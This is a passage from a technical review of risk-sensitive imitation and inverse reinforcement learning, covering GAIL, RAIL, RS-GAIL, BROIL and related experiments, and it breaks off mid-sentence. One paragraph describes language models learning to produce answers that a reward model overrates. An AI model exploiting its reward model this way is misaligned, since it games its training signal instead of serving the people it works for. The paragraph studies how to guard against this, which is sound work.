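Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains two neural networks against each other. One is the policy. The other, the discriminator, takes a state and an action and estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that the pair came from the learner and not from the demonstrator. Training alternates between making these estimates more accurate and changing the policy to make its pairs harder to recognise:

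$$\min_\pi\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log(1-D(s,a))]-H(\pi).$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy and $H(\pi)$ is the bonus for randomising used in maximum causal entropy IRL. $\log D(s,a)$ serves as the policy's cost.

The effect is to match occupancy measures. The occupancy measure of a policy is

$$d^\pi(s,a)=\sum_t\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\pi),$$

and the best possible discriminator is $D=d^\pi/(d^\pi+d^{\pi_E})$. If the learner visits a pair three times as often as the demonstrator does, then $D=0.75$ and the cost is $-0.29$. If it visits a pair a third as often, then $D=0.25$ and the cost is $-1.39$. The policy can therefore lower its total cost by moving from the first pair to the second. With the best discriminator, the first two terms of the objective equal, up to constants, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures,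 which is zero only if they are identical.

Ho and Ermon proved that maximum causal entropy IRL also finds a policy with the demonstrator's occupancy measure, but indirectly. Finding such a policy is an optimisation problem with one constraint for each state-action pair, and the costs that IRL recovers are the Lagrange multipliers on those constraints. GAIL finds the policy without recovering the costs. It also replaces the exact constraints with a divergence, because exactly matching a few recorded trajectories would forbid every state-action pair missing from them.

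If training succeeds, the discriminator ends up outputting 0.5 everywhere, so it doesn't give a robot a cost function to plan with in a new environment. For this reason, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully count GAIL as IRL.

### Close occupancy measures, distant tails

Matching occupancy measures, like matching feature expectations, fixes the expected total cost but constrains the tail much less. In *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) compared occupancy measures using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. They proved that if the learner's occupancy measure is within $\delta$ of the demonstrator's, then the largest possible difference between their CVaRs, over all environments and all cost functions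 that change no faster than the distance between state-action pairs, is at least $\delta/\alpha$.

Suppose that, for a single decision, the demonstrator's cost is always 0, while the learner's is 0 except in one trip in a hundred, when it crashes at a cost of 10. Turning one distribution into the other means moving 1 per cent of the probability by 10, so $\delta=0.1$, which is also the difference in expected cost. Crashes make up a fifth of the learner's worst 5 per cent of outcomes, so its CVaR at level 0.05 is 2, or $0.1/0.05$. A learner whose cost was always 0.1 would be just as far from the demonstrator, but its CVaR would be only 0.1.

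The theorem shows that a good match in Wasserstein distance does not guarantee a safe tail. It describes a worst case, and the original GAIL uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. Only experiments can show how bad the tails of GAIL learners are in practice, and the first two groups to study this got different answers.

### RAIL: a penalty on the learner's tail

Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017), in *RAIL*, compared the total costs of GAIL learners and their demonstrators on simulated robots, and found that the learners more often had very costly runs. Their remedy, risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL), adds the term

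$$\lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z_D^\pi)$$

to GAIL's objective. The learner doesn't know the true cost, so $Z_D^\pi$ is the total cost that the discriminator assigns to one of the learner's trajectories. RAIL computes the CVaR with Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula and trains the reserve $m$ along with the two networks. The extra term penalises the trajectories that are easiest to tell from the demonstrator's. It reduces the true tail risk only to the extent that these are also the costly ones.

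Santara and colleagues tested RAIL on five tasks in the MuJoCo simulator, with between 18 and 240 demonstrated trajectories per task. They ran each policy 50 times and calculated the CVaR of the true cost at level 0.1. The last column of the table gives RAIL's improvement over GAIL as a percentage of the demonstrator's CVaR. Lower costs are better, and most are negative because the simulator gives rewards rather than costs.

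| Task | Demonstrator | GAIL | RAIL | Gain over GAIL (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6.3 | 13.3 | 9.4 | 60.6 |
| Hopper | −2,675 | −1,348 | −3,728 | 89.0 |
| HalfCheetah | −3,357 | −2,221 | −2,946 | 21.6 |
| Walker | −2,311 | −3,359 | −3,940 | 25.1 |
| Humanoid | −4,591 | −1,299 | −4,640 | 72.8 |

RAIL did better than GAIL on all five tasks, but each figure averages only the worst five of 50 runs and has no confidence interval. A single run can change such an average a lot. On Walker, nine tenths of the demonstrator's runs had a cost of −5,403 or less, while its five worst averaged −2,311. One more or one fewer fall among those five could have moved that average by about 1,000, more than the difference between GAIL and RAIL on that task.

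On Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, the RAIL learner had a lower CVaR than the demonstrator. This is useful for avoiding disasters, but it means the learner did not copy the demonstrator's attitude to risk. That fits the aim of Santara and colleagues, who set out to reduce tail risk "irrespective of the expert's risk preferences".

### RS-GAIL: comparing both tails

Lacotte and colleagues wanted the learner to have the lowest possible expected cost among policies whose CVaR is no higher than the demonstrator's. Their method, risk-sensitive GAIL (RS-GAIL), lets the discriminator supply whichever cost function $f$ makes the learner look worst by comparison. Leaving out the bonus for randomising and a term that keeps $f$ well behaved, the objective for a given $\lambda$ is

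$$\min_\pi\max_f\ \mathbb{E}[Z_f^\pi]-\mathbb{E}[Z_f^{\pi_E}]+\lambda\big(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[Z_f^\pi]-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[Z_f^{\pi_E}]\big).$$

The cost function $f$ can be zero everywhere, so the maximum over $f$ is never negative. An exact copy of the demonstrator scores zero under every $f$, so copying exactly is optimal. With $\lambda=0$ the method reduces to GAIL.

Written in the same form, RAIL's objective lacks the last term, the demonstrator's CVaR. To see what this changes, recall that CVaR is the highest expected cost under any reweighting of the trajectories that multiplies no probability by more than $1/\alpha$. Mixing each reweighting with the original probabilities, in the proportion $\lambda$ to 1, gives a set of distorted occupancy measures for the learner, $\mathcal{D}^\pi$, and another for the demonstrator, $\mathcal{D}^{\pi_E}$. The learner's risk enters the objective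 as a maximum over its set. The demonstrator's risk is subtracted, so its maximum becomes a minimum. For the Jensen–Shannon version, the two methods minimise, up to constants and the bonus for randomising,

$$\text{RAIL: }\max_{d\in\mathcal{D}^\pi}\mathrm{JS}(d,\,d^{\pi_E}),\qquad \text{RS-GAIL: }\max_{d\in\mathcal{D}^\pi}\ \min_{d'\in\mathcal{D}^{\pi_E}}\mathrm{JS}(d,\,d').$$

RAIL compares the learner's tail with the demonstrator's average behaviour, whereas RS-GAIL compares tail with tail.

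Leaving out the demonstrator's CVaR affects which $f$ the discriminator chooses, although it would not change the best policy for any fixed $f$, because the CVaR is then a constant. Suppose the demonstrator takes road A on 90 per cent of journeys and road B on 10 per cent, and $f$ can give each road any cost from 0 to 1. Let $\lambda=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.3$, and divide the learner's mean plus weighted CVaR by $1+\lambda$ so that it is on the same scale as the demonstrator's mean. Under RAIL, an exact copy scores 0.033 if $f$ penalises only road A and 0.078 if it penalises only road B, because CVaR increases the weight of the rarer event more. The discriminator therefore penalises road B, and the learner lowers its score by taking that road less often. Its best policy takes road B on about 8.2 per cent of journeys, which scores 0.045 whichever road $f$ penalises. Under RS-GAIL, an exact copy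 scores zero and any other split between the roads scores more.

Like the distributional IRL of Wu and colleagues, RS-GAIL doesn't infer a risk attitude. The user sets the level $\alpha$, and the algorithm tries a finite list of values for $\lambda$.

### Three objections to the RAIL experiments

Lacotte and colleagues also criticised the evidence for RAIL because the standard MuJoCo tasks are deterministic, so their only randomness comes from the policies. A heavy tail in such a task reflects the learner's erratic actions and has little to do with how anyone weighs uncertain events.

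Their second objection is that when they ran the same implementation of GAIL, they did not see the poor tails that Santara and colleagues had reported. Chance could explain part of the disagreement, because each of the earlier averages is based on five runs.

The third objection is to the mathematics used to train RAIL's discriminator. Training requires calculating how a trajectory's total cost changes as the cost function changes, which depends on the states and actions the trajectory visited. The derivation that Santara and colleagues published gives this gradient as $(1-\gamma^L)/(1-\gamma)$ for a trajectory of $L$ steps, which is the same for any two trajectories of equal length. Lacotte and colleagues thought this was wrong and corrected it in their own version of RAIL. The gains in the earlier table are measured in true costs, so an error in the gradient would not invalidate them, but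 it would make it unclear what produced them.

### Four tasks with added noise

Lacotte and colleagues added randomness to four tasks so that risk would matter. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, one in five pushes to one side had a random strength, from zero to eight times the normal force. In Pendulum, they randomly scaled up the torque of one in five actions. In Hopper and Walker, they multiplied the cost of each step by a random number.

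Each learner saw 100 demonstrated trajectories. The score, where lower is better, is the mean cost plus a weighted CVaR at level 0.3, with a weight of 0.5 for CartPole and Pendulum and 0.05 for the two robots. The table shows the average score over the last 100 policies of each of ten runs, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Task | Demonstrator | GAIL | RAIL | RS-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
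| CartPole | −479 | −350 ± 31 | −398 ± 11 | −425 ± 11 |
| Pendulum | 362 | 1,656 ± 63 | 1,973 ± 106 | 1,616 ± 109 |
| Hopper | −6,375 | −5,673 ± 202 | −5,895 ± 231 | −5,882 ± 209 |
| Walker | −7,973 | −6,809 ± 269 | −7,194 ± 251 | −7,226 ± 239 |

CartPole provides the clearest support for RS-GAIL and for the concern behind the theorem. GAIL had a poor tail once the task itself was random. Its mean cost was 11 per cent worse than the demonstrator's, but its CVaR was 63 per cent worse (−109 against −294). RAIL's CVaR was 45 per cent worse than the demonstrator's, and RS-GAIL's was 29 per cent worse.

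The results on the other tasks are less convincing. On Pendulum, no method came near the demonstrator, and RS-GAIL was barely ahead of GAIL. RAIL was level with RS-GAIL or slightly ahead on Hopper, and the two were nearly equal on Walker. With a CVaR multiple of 0.05, the score for these two robots is almost entirely the mean, so their CVaRs are more informative. RS-GAIL had the lowest CVaR of the three learners on both, but its lead over RAIL was 61 on Hopper and 99 on Walker, well within the margins of error of about 200.

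Lacotte and colleagues report larger advantages for RS-GAIL when they average only the ten best of the last 100 policies. RS-GAIL then scores 1,023 on Pendulum against 1,362 for GAIL, and almost equals the demonstrator on Walker. RAIL remains slightly ahead on Hopper. However, picking the ten best requires the true cost, which an imitator doesn't have.

Lacotte and colleagues also tried a version of their method that uses the Wasserstein distance. It scored −312 on CartPole, compared with −290 for GAIL with the same distance, and both did worse than their Jensen–Shannon counterparts. They suspect that the networks were too small for this version, which has to limit the size of the networks' weights.

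The demonstrators in the RAIL and RS-GAIL experiments were all trained policies rather than humans. RAIL used policies that Ho and Ermon had trained to maximise average reward. For RS-GAIL, Lacotte and colleagues trained the CartPole and Pendulum demonstrators with an algorithm that takes CVaR into account. They trained the Hopper and Walker demonstrators on the original deterministic tasks, with no sensitivity to risk, and afterwards added noise to the costs through a random multiplier. They made the multiplier larger and more variable in regions that the demonstrator seldom visited, so that its existing behaviour would appear risk-averse. A learner that reproduces such a policy has copied behaviour that happens to be safe under the new costs, which is weaker evidence that it can imitate risk sensitivity than copying a demonstrator trained to account for risk.

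### Matching the whole distribution of total cost

A single CVaR is a narrow description of someone's attitude to risk. A cost of 10 with probability 0.1 and a cost of 3.33 with probability 0.3 have the same mean and the same CVaR at level 0.3. At level 0.1, their CVaRs are 10 and 3.33. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, therefore propose that the learner should match the demonstrator's entire distribution of total reward. (Their results appear here in terms of costs.)

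Lazzati and Metelli also object that RAIL and RS-GAIL produce policies without memory. Suppose the first stage of a task costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in the second stage the demonstrator can choose a cost of 0 or 1. The demonstrator always chooses 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so the total is always 1. A policy that sees only the current state can't do this. If it chooses each option half the time, it matches the demonstrator's occupancy measure exactly, but its total cost is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Its CVaR at level 0.25 is 2, twice the demonstrator's. Lazzati and Metelli proved that every memoryless policy in this example is at a Wasserstein distance of 0.5 from the demonstrator's distribution of totals.

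If the two distributions of total cost are within $\varepsilon$ in this distance, their means differ by at most $\varepsilon$ and their CVaRs at any level $\alpha$ differ by at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$. The factor $1/\alpha$ also appears in the theorem of Lacotte and colleagues, but here it gives an upper bound on the CVaR gap. In the two-stage example with $\alpha=0.25$, the upper bound is 2 and the actual gap is 1.

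The amount of data needed depends on the choice of distance. Total variation distance counts two nearby totals as completely different, and Lazzati and Metelli constructed a problem in which the number of demonstrations needed under this distance grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Lazzati and Metelli proved that some policy that depends only on the state, the time step and the running total reproduces the demonstrator's distribution exactly, no matter what the demonstrator's own policy depends on. As in their work on utility functions, they round each step's cost to a grid with spacing $\theta$, which adds an error of at most $H\theta$ over $H$ steps.

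They propose two algorithms. Both assume a finite number of states and actions and, unlike GAIL, a known cost function.

- RS-BC is behaviour cloning with the running total added to the state. It counts how often the demonstrator took each action at each combination of state, step and total. In the two-stage example, it would see that the demonstrator always chooses 1 when the total so far is 0. It doesn't need the transition probabilities.
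- RS-KT does need them. It estimates the demonstrator's distribution of totals from the recordings, and then solves a linear program for the policy whose distribution is closest to the estimate.

To guarantee coming within $\varepsilon$ with high probability, RS-BC needs a number of trajectories proportional to the number of states and to $H^6/\varepsilon^3$. For RS-KT, the number is proportional to $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ and doesn't depend on the number of states or actions, because RS-KT estimates only the distribution of a single quantity from data.

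If the cost is unknown, the learner has to match the demonstrator's distribution under every possible cost function at once. Lazzati and Metelli proved that a number of demonstrations proportional to $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ times the number of states and actions is enough if the learner knows the transition probabilities and can solve the resulting optimisation problem. They have no practical algorithm for that problem, so return-distribution matching does not yet replace RS-GAIL in the setting RS-GAIL was designed for.

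### Simulated tests of distribution matching

Lazzati and Metelli compared their algorithms with behaviour cloning and MIMIC-MD, two standard methods that ignore the running total. MIMIC-MD uses the transition probabilities. They generated 50 random problems with two states, two actions and five steps, each with a random demonstrator whose actions could depend on the past. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between each method's distribution of totals and the demonstrator's.

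| Method | 20 trajectories | 300 trajectories | 10,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-BC | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| RS-KT | 0.095 | 0.030 | 0.011 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.099 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| MIMIC-MD | 0.127 | 0.074 | 0.068 |

The standard methods stopped improving at an error of about 0.07 however much data they got, as expected if they lack the necessary memory. When the demonstrators had no memory either, plain behaviour cloning was the best method at every sample size, with an error of 0.003 after 10,000 trajectories against 0.004 for RS-BC. Tracking the total doesn't help in this setting, and it spreads the same data over more cases.

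In problems with 300 states, RS-BC's error barely fell between 20 and 10,000 trajectories, ending at 0.166, while the error of the estimate RS-KT relies on fell from 0.169 to 0.008. Lazzati and Metelli did not run the rest of RS-KT at this size because the linear program was too slow, but RS-KT's error should be at most about twice that of the estimate. RS-KT is sensitive to rounding. In the small problems, raising the grid spacing from 0.05 to 0.5 left it with an error of 0.106 after 10,000 trajectories, worse than ordinary behaviour cloning.

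These demonstrators were randomly generated policies, neither people nor policies trained to avoid risk. The tests therefore measure how faithfully the algorithms reproduce a distribution. They don't compare the algorithms with RAIL or RS-GAIL. Lazzati and Metelli list the lack of real-world data as one limitation.

Even a perfect match holds only in the environment where the demonstrations took place. Suppose the first stage of the earlier example can now also cost 2. RS-BC has no record of what the demonstrator does with a running total of 2, so it picks an action at random.

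## The demonstrator's caution about events and the learner's caution about the reward

RS-BC can only extrapolate in situations that the demonstrator never faced. A learner that infers a cost function can plan in them, but a few demonstrations usually fit many cost functions, which may favor different actions there. One response is to apply CVaR to the learner's own uncertainty about the cost. The formula is the same as for a cautious driver, but the tail contains the cost functions under which a plan does worst, rather than the worst chance events.

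### What each tail covers

Let $Z_C(\tau)$ be the total cost of a trajectory $\tau$ under the cost function $C$. Let $P(C\mid\mathcal{D})$ be the learner's posterior, meaning the probabilities it gives to the candidate cost functions after seeing the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$. The two objectives are

$$\text{Demonstrator:}\quad \min_\pi\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha^{\,\tau\sim\pi}\big[Z_C(\tau)\big],$$

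$$\text{Learner:}\quad \min_\pi\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha^{\,C\sim P(C\mid\mathcal{D})}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[Z_C(\tau)\big]\Big].$$

The demonstrator knows $C$ and guards against the worst $\alpha$ share of trajectories. The learner, which does not know $C$, averages over trajectories under each candidate for $C$ and guards against the worst $\alpha$ share of those candidates.

In the car-following example, following closely costs 2, plus a crash cost $K$ if the car in front brakes, which has probability 0.1. Suppose that either $K$ is known to be 20, or $K$ is 10 with probability 0.75 and 50 with probability 0.25, which also averages 20. With every CVaR at level 0.25, the values of following closely are:

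| Caution about | $K$ known | $K$ uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 4 |
| Events only | 10 | 10 |
| The cost function only | 4 | 7 |
| Both, one CVaR inside the other | 10 | 22 |

Han and colleagues nest two measures as in the last row, but their outer measure covers uncertainty about transition probabilities. They also consider pooling both kinds of uncertainty into one distribution and applying CVaR once. Pooling gives 10 in this example, so the uncertainty about $K$ adds nothing to the value.

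More demonstrations should make the learner less cautious about the cost function, but they give it no reason to ignore the driver's caution about braking. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a similar result for an agent that is unsure about the decision process it faces. The agent's cautious estimate of its future reward is too low on average, by an amount that grows with its risk aversion and shrinks as it collects data.

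### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from a reward function written by a designer instead of from demonstrations. In its example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass, but forgets that the robot might encounter lava. A robot that follows the written function literally may drive through the lava.

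Their robot treats the written function as evidence about what the designer wants. In terms of costs, the probability that a designer with true cost $C$ writes $\tilde C$ is proportional to

$$\exp\big(-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[Z_C\mid\text{the robot plans with }\tilde C\text{ in the training environment}]\big).$$

The training environment had no lava, so a function that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour there as one that ignores it. The robot therefore stays uncertain about lava. Computing the posterior exactly would require solving a planning problem for every function the designer could have written. One approximation uses a sample of these functions. Another runs maximum entropy IRL as if the designer had given $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour that $\tilde C$ produces in training.

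The robot then draws cost functions from the posterior and plans for the worst one, which is CVaR at a level so low that the tail contains a single sample. It can choose the worst function once for the whole path or again at every step. Choosing at every step is more conservative and worked much better in preliminary tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this is because a small set of samples may not include any single function that penalises every dangerous terrain.

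The choice made by worst-case planning over cost functions can change when a different constant is added to each candidate, a problem that caution about events does not have. Suppose route A costs 1 under one candidate and 5 under another, while route B costs 4 and 4.5. B has the better worst case. But measured relative to A, B is 3 worse under the first candidate and 0.5 better under the second, so A has the better worst case. Translation invariance doesn't prevent this, because it only covers adding the same constant in every outcome. The designer of the method cannot infer these constants from behaviour and so has to choose a reference point. Of the three that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried, the robot's average behaviour in training worked best.

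The tests used simulated maps and simulated designers. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, with no lava, while lava covered 5 per cent of the test map. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 noisy measurements of each cell. A robot using the method entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward function literally. The task was much harder for both robots when a classifier first sorted each cell into one of the known terrain types, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The method also avoids anything unfamiliar, including things the designer would have liked, such as a pot of gold.

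Follow-up work has used the posterior in different ways. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines functions written for several environments and minimises the average expected cost over the posterior. This is equivalent to planning with the average cost function, so the spread of the posterior has no effect. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim of cautious planning as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the posterior. Low variance alone is a poor guide, though, because an action whose reward is equally bad across the posterior has no variance.

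### BROIL: between the average and the tail

Planning for the worst candidate gives a far-fetched cost function as much influence as a likely one. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, proposed a compromise called BROIL, which minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_C\big[\psi(\pi,C)\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha^{\,C}\big[\psi(\pi,C)\big].$$

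Here $\psi(\pi,C)$ is either the policy's expected total cost under $C$, or that cost minus the demonstrator's. With $\lambda=1$ the learner plans for the average cost function, and with $\lambda=0$ it considers only the tail.

For a finite number of states and actions, this is a linear program. Let $C_1,\dots,C_N$ be samples from the posterior with probabilities $p_i$, and let $d$ be the policy's occupancy measure. The expected cost under $C_i$ is $C_i^\top d$, which is linear in $d$. Adding Rockafellar and Uryasev's reserve $m$ gives

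$$\min_{d,\,m,\,z}\ \lambda\sum_i p_i\,C_i^\top d+(1-\lambda)\Big(m+\frac1\alpha\sum_i p_i z_i\Big)$$

subject to $d\ge0$, $z_i\ge0$, $z_i\ge C_i^\top d-m$, and, for every state $s$,

$$\sum_a d(s,a)=p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}T(s\mid s',a')\,d(s',a'),$$

where $p_0$ is the distribution of the starting state. The last condition makes the visits to each state equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. Dividing $d(s,a)$ by the total for its state gives the policy.

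This is easier than planning for the CVaR of a total cost over events, because the learner doesn't need to track the cost so far. Brown and colleagues solved a grid of 3,600 states in an average of 119 seconds on a laptop. They compare this with two hours for a similar grid using the 2015 program by Chow and colleagues, which is cautious about events. Hau and colleagues later showed that this program is inexact.

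BROIL's objective can favour randomising. Suppose one of two roads costs 10 and the other costs nothing, and the learner has no idea which. Either road has a worst case of 10, but a coin toss between them has an expected cost of 5 under both candidate cost functions, so BROIL with $\lambda=0$ selects the toss. A passenger who is cautious about events gains nothing, because half of the journeys still cost 10.

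Brown and colleagues' first test shows this kind of hedging. A factory can replace parts in an ageing machine or leave them alone. Leaving them alone is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive, especially when the machine is old. They drew 2,000 cost functions and set $\alpha=0.01$. With $\lambda=1$ the policy never replaces anything. With $\lambda=0$ it always replaces parts in the oldest of the four stages and sometimes does so in the middle two. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ greatly reduced the tail costs while raising the average cost only slightly.

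In the second test, a single demonstration on a grid showed some preference for white cells over red ones, but did not show how bad red was. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\lambda=0$, the version that measures cost relative to the demonstrator avoided red completely. The version that uses the cost itself cut through one red cell, because white cells might also have a high cost and the detour crossed more of them. The choice of reference point changed what counted as cautious. Both versions had better average and tail performance than maximum entropy IRL and an older worst-case method. But Brown and colleagues calculated these figures over the same posterior that BROIL optimised, so they don't show how well BROIL does when the posterior is wrong.

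### Larger tasks and newer posteriors

The linear program requires a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) introduced PG-BROIL, which needs neither. It runs the current policy, scores the same trajectories under every sampled cost function, and identifies which cost functions fall in the tail. It then adjusts the policy to lower its cost, giving extra weight to those cost functions. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.2$, a cost function in the worst fifth counts six times as much as one outside it. Sampling more cost functions takes more computation but no more experience of the environment.

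In the TrashBot task, a simulated robot was meant to collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border. It learned from three comparisons, each between two runs steered by a person. In the Reacher task, a robot arm was meant to reach a target, and the test environments sometimes had a region of unknown cost in the way. No demonstration had entered that region. The table shows averages per episode.

| Method | Rubbish collected | Steps in grey border | Steps at Reacher target | Steps in unknown region |
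|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 39.9 | 11.3 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| RAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Average over the posterior | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |

Javed and colleagues attribute RAIL's poor result to its kind of caution, which guards against chance events under a single learned cost. But RAIL was given only the better run of each pair and none of the hand-chosen features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of caution. The last two rows are more informative because both methods used the same posterior. On Reacher, the average reward function slightly favoured the unknown region, and the robot that planned with it often entered that region.

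The TrashBot result uses $\lambda=0.8$, the best of several values, which still puts most of the weight on the average. Choosing the best value requires knowing the true reward. Values near zero could also make training unstable. In a navigation task, the policy trained with $\lambda=0$ did worse both on average and in the tail than the one trained with $\lambda=0.2$.

Most Bayesian IRL methods can compute a posterior over rewards only for small problems. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to approximate the distribution of the optimal $Q$-values. The Bellman equation then gives the distribution of rewards in one step, so there is no need to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward. Its method is the first Bayesian IRL method trained from raw pixels. A learner can use the resulting posterior to plan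 with CVaR.

Developers of language models face a related problem when they fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers and then train the language model to score well on it. The language model can learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show that three common precautions are versions of entropic risk applied to a set of reward models. Entropic risk gives the average score when $\theta$ is very small, the worst score when $\theta$ is very large, and the average minus a variance penalty when the uncertainty is Gaussian. When the uncertainty isn't Gaussian, the variance penalty can put an answer below the lowest score that any of the models gave it. This violates monotonicity, so variance penalties aren't coherent risk measures. Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR for heavy-tailed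 uncertainty.

### Cost maps for off-road driving

The vehicle tests come from off-road driving. In *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023) trained 16 neural networks on about an hour of human driving. Each network uses laser measurements of the terrain to assign a cost to every half-metre cell of a map. The planner uses CVaR to combine each cell's 16 costs. Its vehicle model is deterministic, so the caution concerns only the terrain costs.

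Taking CVaR cell by cell is more cautious than taking the CVaR of a whole path. If one network gives two cells costs of 10 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 10, a path through both cells costs 10 under either network, but adding up the worst cost of each cell gives 20.

An all-terrain vehicle drove a 1.6 km course with each of four cost maps, and a safety driver took over when necessary.

| Cost map | Interventions | Distance driven autonomously (m) | Speed (m/s) |
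|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle height only | 7 | 1,465 | 3.21 |
| Learned, average of the lowest tenth | 4 | 1,482 | 3.25 |
| Learned, mean | 3 | 1,498 | 3.29 |
| Learned, CVaR at level 0.1 | 4 | 1,592 | 3.14 |

Triest and colleagues report 57 per cent fewer interventions than the baseline, but they got that figure using the mean, which is risk-neutral. The test therefore supports learning costs from drivers but doesn't show that caution made the vehicle safer. Caution did change the route. At level 0.1 the vehicle went around grass about 25 cm high, while under the optimistic setting, which isn't a coherent risk measure, it drove through taller patches.

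They left open how to choose the CVaR level. In *TravSUITE*, Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026) adjust it as the vehicle drives, making the vehicle more cautious at high speed and less cautious when it is making little progress. A single network, trained on part of a data set of about four hours of expert driving, predicts a distribution of costs for each cell. On a snowy 1.4 km course, adding CVaR reduced collisions from two to none and interventions from two to one, while the average speed fell from 4.79 to 4.49 metres per second. The clearest difference came at some traffic cones, which were absent from the training data. The vehicle planned a path through them without CVaR and went around them with it. The method is meant for cases like this, but the collision and intervention counts are so small that they could easily change on another run.

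PATH, the remote-control study with 15 operators, instead uses the spread between its five cost maps, which reflects the learner's uncertainty, to represent the operator's attitude to risk. It plans with the highest costs for operators who describe themselves as conservative. If more data made the five maps agree, the conservative and aggressive settings would become the same, although the operators would still differ in their attitudes to risk.

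### Caution counted twice

Brown and colleagues deliberately do not match the demonstrator's attitude to risk, so that the learner can be safer than the demonstrator. But they compute their posterior with the Boltzmann model, which assumes a risk-neutral demonstrator. If the demonstrator is cautious, the inferred costs reflect that caution. Bajgar and colleagues use the same model and note that demonstrations then provide information only about the expected reward.

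As shown earlier, a risk-neutral learner that watches the CVaR driver at $p=0.1$ infers a crash cost of 80 instead of 20. How this error affects the robot depends on how the robot plans. The driver values following closely at 10.

| Inferred crash cost | How the robot plans | Value of following closely |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Expected cost | 10 |
| 60, 80 or 100, equally likely | CVaR over the three candidates, level 1/3 | 12 |
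| 80 | CVaR over events, level 0.25 | 34 |
| 20 | CVaR over events, level 0.25 | 10 |

The robot in the third row makes the error described earlier. It counts the driver's caution twice, once in the inflated crash cost and again in its own CVaR. If keeping back has a cost of 20, this robot keeps back, although the driver would much rather follow closely.

BROIL adds much less in this example because it takes the tail over possible crash costs and the ordinary expectation over events. The extra 2 reflects uncertainty about the driver and would disappear as the posterior narrowed. A robot can count the driver's caution exactly once in either of two ways. It can plan by expected cost using the inflated crash cost, which works only while braking is rare, or it can infer the true crash cost and the driver's risk measure and apply that measure to events.

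### A posterior that is confidently wrong

Caution about the cost function protects against errors to which the learner assigns some probability. If the learner has the wrong model of the demonstrator, the posterior can concentrate on the wrong cost function and leave almost no probability in the tail.

As shown earlier, a risk-neutral learner that watches the driver only in heavy traffic, at $p=0.5$, infers a crash cost of 40. Suppose the learner uses the Boltzmann model with $\beta=1$ and starts with crash costs of 20, 40 and 80 as equally likely. It sees the driver keep back when that costs 20 and follow closely when keeping back costs 24. It then assigns a probability of 99.96 per cent to 40, 0.04 per cent to the true cost of 20, and about one in 50 million to 80.

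In light traffic, at $p=0.1$, a crash cost of 40 gives following closely a cost of 6 instead of the driver's 10, so the robot wrongly follows closely when keeping back costs 8. CVaR over the posterior at level 0.01 still gives 6 to several decimal places. The robot's decision would change only if $\alpha$ were below about one in 25 million, and more demonstrations in heavy traffic would lower that threshold further. Planning for the worst candidate on the list would work here, but only because it ignores the demonstrations.

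Several studies of reward inference support the concern. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and found that assuming a Boltzmann demonstrator harmed inference far more than the biases did when the learner knew about them. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studied learners that are wrong about which options a person had. In the most extreme case, the learner takes the person's choice to be the worst available option and moves strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, constructed small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also found reasonable conditions under which this error grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model, so improving the model helps.

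Training several networks instead of one doesn't solve the problem. Hahami and colleagues stress that pessimism is only as informative as the distribution it is computed from, and cite evidence that reward models in an ensemble can fail in the same way. If every network learns from the same cautious drivers under the same risk-neutral assumption, they can all learn the same wrong cost.

A better remedy is to include the risk measure among the things the learner is unsure about:

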